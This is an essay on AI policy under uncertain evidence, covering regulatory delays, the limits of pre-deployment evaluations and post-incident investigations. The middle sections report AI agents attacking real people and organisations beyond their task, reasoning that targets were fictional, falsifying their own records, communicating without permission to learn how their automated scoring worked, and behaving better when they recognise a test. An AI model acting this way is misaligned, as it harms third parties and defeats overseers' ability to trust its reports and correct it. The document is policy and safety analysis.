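In AI, many of those who ask for more evidence have no product to protect. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper and colleagues describe them as a diverse coalition of politicians, academics and investors. The paper's main argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that researchers can study some risks far more easily than others, so a government that waits for strong evidence on every risk will systematically neglect those that are hard to study.

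They find several biases in the available evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect openly prejudiced statements from a language model, but subtler associations persist even in models trained to avoid such statements. Many tests meant to measure harmlessness actually track a model's general ability. A harm without precedent leaves no record until it occurs. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

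The other biases concern the researchers. Most come from similar backgrounds in a few countries, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found far more emphasis on performance than on users' rights or ethical principles. Technology companies also do or fund much of the research. These biases make a lack of evidence a poor sign of safety, as it was with asbestos. Bias can also exaggerate risk, since researchers can win attention by reporting alarming behaviour.

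Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting duties sooner, because they produce the missing information. If a government requires developers to register large models and the models prove harmless, some companies will have done unnecessary paperwork.

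They propose 15 goals for rules of this kind, which fall into five groups.

| What the rules would provide | Goals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A national AI governance institute |
| Basic facts about each system | Registration; intended uses and scale; computing power used |
| Knowledge of the risks | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks to society; security measures; shutdown procedures |
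| Information from actual use | Monitoring reports after release; labels on AI-generated content; incident reports |
| Scrutiny | Access to these documents for the public (redacted) and the authorities (in full); power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers; protection for whistleblowers |

The last group is included because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in court. A company that follows such advice never creates the record, so it has less to withhold. If the law requires the record and lets courts compare it with other companies' records, omitting a danger also becomes risky.

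Companies may object that these duties are burdensome or will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. They add that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. IRIS poses a harder problem for their proposal, because it was also an institution for producing evidence. Its staff grew from about 8 to 37 full-time posts between 2000 and 2007, while the number of assessments it completed fell from five a year to two. It had no legal deadlines, and other agencies could hold up its work. Lawmakers could end up waiting for an AI institute with the same weaknesses.

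On the other side, Casper and colleagues single out *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It calls for a high standard of evidence about risks before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues consider its four milestones too vague for anyone to know when they have been met, and note that five of its authors had industry affiliations that the article did not list. Readers should have known about those ties, but the argument deserves an answer regardless, because good evidence makes a damaging false alarm less likely.

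The two sides partly agree. Advocates of evidence-based policy acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used inconclusive research to block regulation. Many of them also want governments to help gather evidence faster by encouraging tests before release, requiring developers to publish safety information, protecting outside researchers from legal threats and tracking harm after release. Most of these measures would fit in the table above. The two sides still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model. Some advocates of a high standard would consider only marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing technology. That test is sensible where a comparison exists, for instance between a chatbot and a search engine, but much less useful for a danger that no earlier technology posed.

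### Two postponements in AI law

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked for more evidence. He wrote that the state's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes him as also insisting that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Supporters of the bill had reason to fear an indefinite delay.

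After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on transparency and follows much of their advice. The wait does not seem to have resolved every objection, since Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and SB 53 also concentrates on these. Companies that had opposed SB 1047 ended up with weaker duties. But the review was public, and the state acted on it within months of its completion. The EPA, by contrast, took 13 years after the Academy's 2011 review to finish its assessment of formaldehyde.

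The EU's postponement was different. Under the AI Act, duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The case for the delay is practical. The Act sets general requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the details to technical standards. The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline. Without standards, a small company would have to guess what counts as accurate enough and might have to rebuild its product when the standards appeared. Authorities would also find it harder to check compliance consistently.

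Critics, including digital rights groups, reply that the standards are only one way to meet the duties, so the duties can apply without them. People will still face automated decisions about jobs and credit without the protections lawmakers promised. Companies that prepared on time lose the benefit of doing so, and those that lobbied for more time learn that lobbying works. Industry experts also sit on the committees that write the standards, so the industry has some influence over how quickly the committees finish.

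Both arguments have merit, but unfinished standards have no bearing on whether the danger is real. EU lawmakers had already decided that these uses needed safeguards, and the standards were meant to explain how to comply. Their absence could justify postponing the detailed technical duties, but it is a weaker reason to postpone simpler ones, such as keeping records. The final law does limit the delay. The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so slow work on the standards cannot prolong the wait unless they amend the law again.

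### Reviews that keep a product out

If the default is to hold a product back, delay helps its opponents and competitors. For example, in 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that makers of generic Vancocin, a drug for a dangerous gut infection, could prove equivalence to the original through laboratory tests. ViroPharma, which sold the original, petitioned the agency to require trials in patients. In 2017, the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, alleged that ViroPharma had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits against the agency by 2012 to delay competition. The FDA rejected the petition in April 2012 and approved generic versions the same day.

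The courts dismissed the commission's case because the conduct had ended years earlier, so they never ruled on whether the petitions were a sham. Like the tobacco companies, ViroPharma was asking for a higher standard of proof, which it could defend by arguing that patients with a serious infection deserved strong evidence that a copy worked. It kept its market for as long as the regulator considered the request.

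The same could happen in AI if a law barred the release of new models until a review had ended. An established developer could ask for one more test of a rival's model, perhaps citing a real danger. Officials might also prefer never to finish, since they risk more blame for approving a harmful model than for delaying a useful one. The US pause on gain-of-function research continued for 19 months after the government's advisers finished their review, though no company pushed for the extension. A review that blocks a product therefore needs a deadline as much as one that leaves the product on sale.

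### Signs of a good-faith wait

Motives are hard to establish while a review is open. The tobacco memos, for example, took many years to become public. But outsiders can examine the terms of a wait when it begins.

People who want a decision to wait for an inquiry should state the question it is meant to answer and how the answer would affect the decision. "Is this model safe?" will never have a final answer, but "Can it still help a novice make a biological weapon with its safeguards on?" might. In 2006, a National Academies committee reviewed trichloroethylene, a solvent the EPA had been assessing for eight years. The committee advised the agency to finish the assessment with the data it had, because further studies would make the risk estimate more precise but were not needed for a credible one. Policymakers can likewise ask whether any proposed study is needed for a credible answer or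 would only make the answer more precise.

A good-faith wait also has an end date and a rule for what happens if that date passes. The 18 months that Inhofe mentioned in 2004 had no such rule. In 2008, the EPA weakened a similar limit by saying it would "generally" suspend an assessment for no more than 18 months. GAO recommended allowing suspensions only in exceptional circumstances, and Stephenson suggested announcing assessments two years ahead so interested parties could do their research first. In 2013, the EPA adopted "Stopping Rules" for when an assessment should still include new studies. Such a cut-off would be especially useful in AI, where a new model or test appears every few weeks and gives people another reason to wait.

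Reviewers need access to the data and should decide for themselves what is relevant. A developer that asks for time to investigate an incident but refuses to share its logs is asking the public to trust an account that nobody can check. Reviewers should also be able to see outside pressure, so any comment on a draft from another agency or a competitor should be on the record.

Those in charge should also commit, before they know the findings, to publishing them. Some details of an AI evaluation could help attackers, so it may be best to give the authorities a full version and everyone else a redacted one, as Casper and colleagues propose. That risk would justify removing a passage, but not withholding a finished report for years.

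Finally, they should state in advance what each finding would lead them to do, which is called an if-then commitment. In Transformer's example, the developer of a model that can replace an expert adviser on making biological or chemical weapons would release it only if determined users reliably failed to obtain that advice. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on the response. Transformer acknowledges that the tests need to improve and that companies may break voluntary promises under competitive pressure. It also argues that anyone sincerely committed to evidence-based regulation should be willing to name such triggers. Nobody named one for formaldehyde in 2004, so when the study confirmed the danger, the industry could ask for another review. People who want to keep a model off the market should likewise say which test results would persuade them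 to accept its release.

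## How much can an AI evaluation or investigation settle, and how fast?

An if-then commitment works only if somebody can tell whether its trigger has occurred. Pre-deployment evaluations are meant to determine this for unreleased frontier models. A good evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability or tends to misbehave, but it can hardly ever rule these problems out.

### What a clean result means

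Part of the reason is that rare failures take many tests to detect. Suppose testers give a model 300 tasks and it does nothing harmful in any of them. A model that misbehaved in 1% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But a model that misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 300 97% of the time. If users gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about 100 times a day. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need the model to pass about 30,000 tasks without misbehaving.

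A short test can miss even a common failure. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the challenge in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, AISI would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five runs.

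These figures assume that the test resembles real use. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform in use. Anthropic had met this problem with another model, Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) before letting it work as an agent more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was worried about long tasks on networked computers, which are hard to test thoroughly in a day.

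Testing what a model can do is easier than testing what it will do. To measure a capability, testers can give the model good tools, clear instructions and plenty of time. A success proves that the capability exists, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because someone with more time or a better method might succeed. To measure behaviour, testers must also work out whether the model would act the same way outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls such evaluations "still nascent".

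The main difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as the 2026 safety report warned. UK AISI has since measured how much this can confuse the results. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes testing an OpenAI model before its public release. In simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model attacked people unconnected to its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic across 100 such scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

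| Model | Runs in which it attempted an attack | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
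| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack seemed impractical, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave better reasons. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognise that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real and how much comes from models behaving well because they recognise the test.

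High rates of bad behaviour are also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated during the July test, when they were real. Testers who excused every attack on a supposedly simulated target would have excused that real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model states that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right when deciding whether to take precautions, although the exact rates shouldn't carry much weight.

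### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation after an incident avoids some of these problems, because the failure has already happened in the real world and left records. The quality of the investigation depends on who can see those records and for how long. The best-documented example is the inquiry into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

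*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes how slowly OpenAI learned that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

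On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators could address seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
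- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

In a presentation on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. Under the terms, the investigators could not examine either issue. They also could not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would be effective. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted it, no redaction had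 removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The original plan was for two days on site. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had provided about 280 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators warned in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the records were. On a second two-day visit in early August, they found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of that activity. The company then collected a far more complete set and invited the investigators back for two more days. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which accounted for nearly all of the agents' messages to one another.

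More data changed the investigators' findings as well as their confidence in them. They learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small trials, and could not rule out having missed more sophisticated cases. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they would have taken those records at face value.

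The report came out on 26 August. It found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test's automated scoring worked.

Three people could not read records on that scale in six days, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of computing paid for by OpenAI. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators warned this could weaken their investigation. The analysis agents had worse judgment than human researchers, and people found their work hard to check. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent described a malicious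 and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. A second agent, asked to review that account, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The investigators had no evidence that either agent had understated the matter on purpose, but if a future model did so to protect other models, this method might not reveal it.

### Was the access good enough?

Critics called the team too small and the terms too narrow. They objected that the company under investigation had chosen the dates and the questions, could edit the result, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Some argued that such a report should not be called independent, and that the law should require companies to give access after serious incidents.

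METR and Redwood were more favourable, writing that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" and stressing the value of bringing in outsiders while the company's own inquiry was still under way. OpenAI had supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, made nine researchers available, and twice extended the visit when the investigators pointed out gaps. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They said this influenced some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions.

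Shortly before this investigation began, METR described what it would want from a full one. That description is a fairer standard than either side's verdict. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, and the table compares it with the access OpenAI gave.

| | METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, within four weeks overall |
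| Records of the incident | Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for the main week, after two requests for more |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The models involved | Freedom to run all of them and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind most of the activity |
| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour during training | Outside the scope |

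By the end, the investigation did fairly well at establishing what happened (the first three rows), but it could do very little to explain why (the last two). OpenAI said it had also shut its own researchers out of the unreleased model as a precaution after the incident. That may have been sensible, but it prevented the most direct experiment, which is to put the same model in a similar situation and change one thing at a time.

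The critics are therefore right that nobody can judge from the report whether OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, but the outside investigators had not seen it in advance, and checking it was not part of their task. Still, as the investigators say, the public knows much more than it would have learned from OpenAI alone. For example, the outside report showed that the agents could already generate the test answers and were trying to hide how they had obtained them when they attacked Hugging Face. Many people had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

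The precedent's usefulness depends on what other companies copy. The two extensions contributed more to the findings than anything in the original terms, and OpenAI was free to refuse both. A company that copied only the written agreement would offer outsiders two days and whatever records it selected.

### Replaying an incident

AISI could run the experiments that METR could not. It had conducted the July test in which Mythos 5 affected real people, so it held the records, and it could still run the model. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. A week later, the institute published an account of the incident, in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs across all the models.

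That account did not explain why Mythos 5 had carried out the attack. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as fictional characters in the exercise, so the most charitable explanation was that it had made an honest mistake. If so, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the model's situation just before a key step. An agent on a long task periodically receives a summary of its earlier work, because it cannot process all of that work at once. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

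With about four of the edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A simple misunderstanding can't explain that pattern. Five of the six other models in this part of the study also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

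The researchers also listed 15 arguments that Mythos 5 and other models gave for believing the target was fictional, none of which supported that conclusion. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's owner must be an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing the task, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", in which the conclusion that lets the model proceed influences how it treats the evidence.

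This finding helps in choosing a remedy. A developer who believed the honest-mistake theory might only have given the model better information about its surroundings, and the replays suggest that this would not have been enough. But the replays do not show what produced the tendency. The researchers suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. They also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives the models' behaviour.

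Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would explain why its actions didn't match its answers. If that is the cause, Anthropic could add such tasks to the training. If the rewards for finishing a task were too strong, the added training might leave the incentive in place, and Anthropic would have to change the rewards as well.

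The institute published these results on 23 October, 87 days after it detected the incident. It had the advantages of a willing developer, full records and a working copy of the model. Its own decision to allow internet access had made the incident possible, but this study covered only the models' behaviour. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which had not yet taken place when the study was published.

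### Late, out of date or unexplained

Even a well-run review may deliver its findings after the decision has been made in practice. In its other large project of 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside leading companies might escape human control. The assessment took four weeks, ending on 16 March, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) nine weeks later. That is fast compared with the year that air accident investigators may take, but the companies could go on developing and using their agents throughout.

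Investigating quickly can also make the findings less accurate. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an automated search, which missed a set of records. Staff discovered the gap in August, while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The quick disclosure was still worthwhile because it allowed the affected organisations to respond, but its count of incidents was incomplete.

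Findings can also be out of date when they arrive, because the developer has already replaced the model they describe. AISI's study of Mythos 5 also covered its successor, Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 17 days after publication. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, about seven weeks after AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, developers will usually replace a model version before a three-month investigation of it ends.

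This matters more because, judging by AISI's figures, a model can behave very differently from the one before it. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to 0.3% in Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. Anyone relying on the previous model's result would have greatly overestimated the rate for Mythos 5.1 and underestimated it for the two later OpenAI models. Old findings still help evaluators decide what to test. AISI built its 100 scenarios around the kind of attack it had seen in July, and could then run them on GPT-6 Astra before release.

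Finally, a review can establish that a fault exists without settling its cause, as AISI's study of Mythos 5 did. How much the cause matters depends on the decision. A developer that wants to fix a model, or to show that a new version no longer has the fault, needs to know the cause, because otherwise it can judge the fix only by tests that the model may recognise. A regulator deciding whether agents should have internet access during dangerous tests needs to know only that agents sometimes attack real targets. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, 12 weeks before its researchers could offer even a partial explanation.

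## What can be done before the findings are in?

AISI did not need to explain what had gone wrong before stopping its test. Authorities in other fields can also take measures short of a full restriction.

| Tool | Trigger | Proof needed | Duration | Route of appeal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent safety recommendation | A hazard that could soon cause a similar accident | Preliminary findings | Open until resolved | The recipient may refuse, with public reasons | Vote of the investigating board |
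| Interim suspension of a permit | Unreasonable risk to the public | The regulator's own judgement | No set time | A hearing within weeks | The company shows that it has fixed the fault |
| Provisional health measure | A possible danger and too little science to assess it | Available relevant information | Until a review "within a reasonable period" | A trade dispute or a court case | New evidence |
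| Merger waiting period | Notice of a large merger | None | 30 days, or longer if the authorities ask for more information | Not needed, since a longer block requires a court order | Expiry |
| If-then commitment | A test result near a stated threshold | Whatever the commitment specifies | Until safeguards are ready | Usually none | Safeguards work, or the company revises its promise |

### Urgent recommendations

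The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It cannot order changes, but it can recommend them at any point in an investigation. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 131 recommendations for 2025, 14 of them urgent. The board has reserved the urgent label for action needed to avoid an imminent loss in a similar accident, according to NTSB's *Status Definitions*.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Within a week, the FAA temporarily barred most helicopters from flying over the Potomac River near the airport. The restriction was due to lapse on 31 March, so someone had to decide what would follow long before investigators could explain the collision.

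The NTSB released *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025) on 11 March. The report relied mainly on a chart and some flight records. A helicopter flying over the river's eastern bank at 200 feet, the maximum height allowed, would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to one of the runways. In just over three years, airliners and helicopters had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other 85 times. The board could call the route an "intolerable risk" on this evidence, without knowing what the crew of the helicopter that crashed had seen or why it was flying too high.

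The proposed ban would close only one stretch of the route, and only while airliners were landing or taking off on that runway, which handled about 4% of arrivals and 5% of departures. The board also asked for an alternative route, because police and the Coast Guard relied on this one and making helicopters wait in the air would add to busy controllers' work. Three days later the FAA (2025) went further and closed the stretch permanently.

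The board determined the probable cause in January 2026, more than ten months after its urgent recommendations. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the route first among the causes. It also cites overworked controllers, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner, and altimeter errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots. These findings led to 50 new recommendations, so the investigation was well worth finishing even though the most urgent step had not depended on it.

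Recommendations are limited because recipients can decline them. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Transportation Secretary to reply within 90 days. The Secretary may refuse but must give reasons, which the board publishes. In its final findings, the board also blames the FAA for failing to act on earlier recommendations. Investigators of AI incidents would still benefit from the same freedom to make recommendations early. With it, the outside investigators at OpenAI could have advised every developer in August 2026 to disconnect dangerous tests from the internet, before anyone understood why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

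### Suspending one company's permit

A suspension takes effect whether or not the company agrees. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath and travelled another 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

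The day after the accident, Cruise showed officials a video of it. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car then moved again. The department learned this from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless taxis and driverless testing, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

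The department did not yet know why the car had pulled over. In its order, it claimed only that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians. A companion *Order of Suspension* for the testing permit cites a rule that the department must act at once if safety requires it. But the measure was fairly narrow, since Cruise could still test with a safety driver, as CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reported, and other companies' driverless cars stayed on the road.

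Later inquiries supported the safety ground. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the car had mistaken the accident for a side collision and so pulled over, and the company recalled 950 cars to change the software. The evidence on the second ground was mixed. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble, and that they had not told officials what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive the department. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the accident in a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. It took more than a year to sort out who had misled whom, but the department could protect pedestrians without waiting for that, because the video alone showed what the car had done.

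Cruise never carried paying passengers in driverless cars again. Its chief executive resigned within a month, it laid off about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The suspension can't explain all of this, because Cruise itself chose to halt its driverless cars in other states two days later, and General Motors cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. But a suspension with "no set time", as California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) put it, is reversible only in theory if the company runs out of money or support before it can satisfy the regulator. The unrecoverable cost K in the earlier calculation can therefore be large for such a suspension.

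### Provisional measures and the precautionary principle

International trade law has a more general rule for acting on incomplete evidence. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* covers food safety and animal and plant diseases. It normally forbids a country to maintain a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence, because governments might otherwise invent health risks to protect their own farmers. Article 5.7 makes an exception when the evidence is insufficient, allowing a country to act provisionally on the information available. The country must then seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

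The duty to keep looking for evidence is enforceable. Japan required fruit exporters to prove separately for each variety that their treatment killed a particular moth. The United States complained, and in 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, because it had neither sought the missing information nor reviewed the rule in time. The agreement was only four years old, but the judges accepted that the information would have been fairly easy to collect. How long a government can reasonably take therefore depends on how hard the research is, which is a sensible standard for AI too. Testing whether a safeguard works may take weeks, while finding out how a model acquired a tendency to deceive may take much longer.

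Governments can also restrict a product by never deciding whether to approve it. *European Communities Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a commentary on another WTO case, describes the complaint that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops until it could agree on stricter rules. In 2006, a WTO panel found that the freeze had caused undue delay, but took no position on whether the crops were safe. Applicants who hear nothing have less to argue against than they would with a provisional measure, which comes with reasons that others can challenge.

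The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the EU means to act in such cases. Officials should first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may act, provided that the measure

- is proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
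- treats comparable cases alike
- is consistent with earlier measures
- follows an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- remains open to review as the science develops.

The Commission also wants officials to specify who must produce the missing evidence. It ties the end of a measure to scientific progress rather than a fixed date, and says authorities should not use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse excessive delays. But if research is slow for legitimate reasons, a provisional measure can last for many years without breaking any rule.

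In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the more basic objection that a strong precautionary principle, which demands action against any possible serious harm, forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who followed it in March 2021 could neither have kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine, because of the clots, nor suspended it, because unvaccinated people might die of Covid-19. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

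This objection mostly does not apply to the Commission's version, which does not demand action against every possible harm. It requires officials to compare the consequences of acting and not acting, and to consider milder alternatives, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that most experts do not think the principle calls for any specific measure, such as a ban. Sunstein himself accepted the weaker claim that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction, and he favoured extra precautions against catastrophes.

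But this reply loses much of what made the principle attractive. Once officials weigh both sides, the answer depends on their estimates, and the principle mainly determines what they may do without proof. The Commission still gives health more weight than economic interests, which helps when a company's profits are at stake, but not when there are health risks on both sides, as with the vaccine or an AI model that could help both doctors and people who want to make weapons.

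### What happens when the clock runs out

A review clock prevents open-ended waits by setting a deadline and specifying what happens if the review is unfinished by then. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities do nothing in that time, the companies may merge. A request for more information extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially supplied it. The authorities must go to court to block the merger for longer.

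The second stage gives companies a reason to hand over documents promptly, because the clock stops until the documents arrive and a slow company only delays its own merger. If time ran out after 30 days regardless, a company with something to hide could hand over the important documents on day 29. But the authorities have a reason to ask for more than they need. Companies sometimes withdraw their notice and file it again, giving officials another 30 days, in the hope of avoiding a broad request.

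The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, but if it misses that target, the drug stays off the market. The manufacturer therefore wants to provide its data quickly.

| If time runs out | Who has a reason to delay | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The product or deal goes ahead | The company under review | Starting the clock only when the data are complete |
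| The product or deal stays on hold | Competitors, and officials who fear blame | A duty to give reasons, and a right to go to court |

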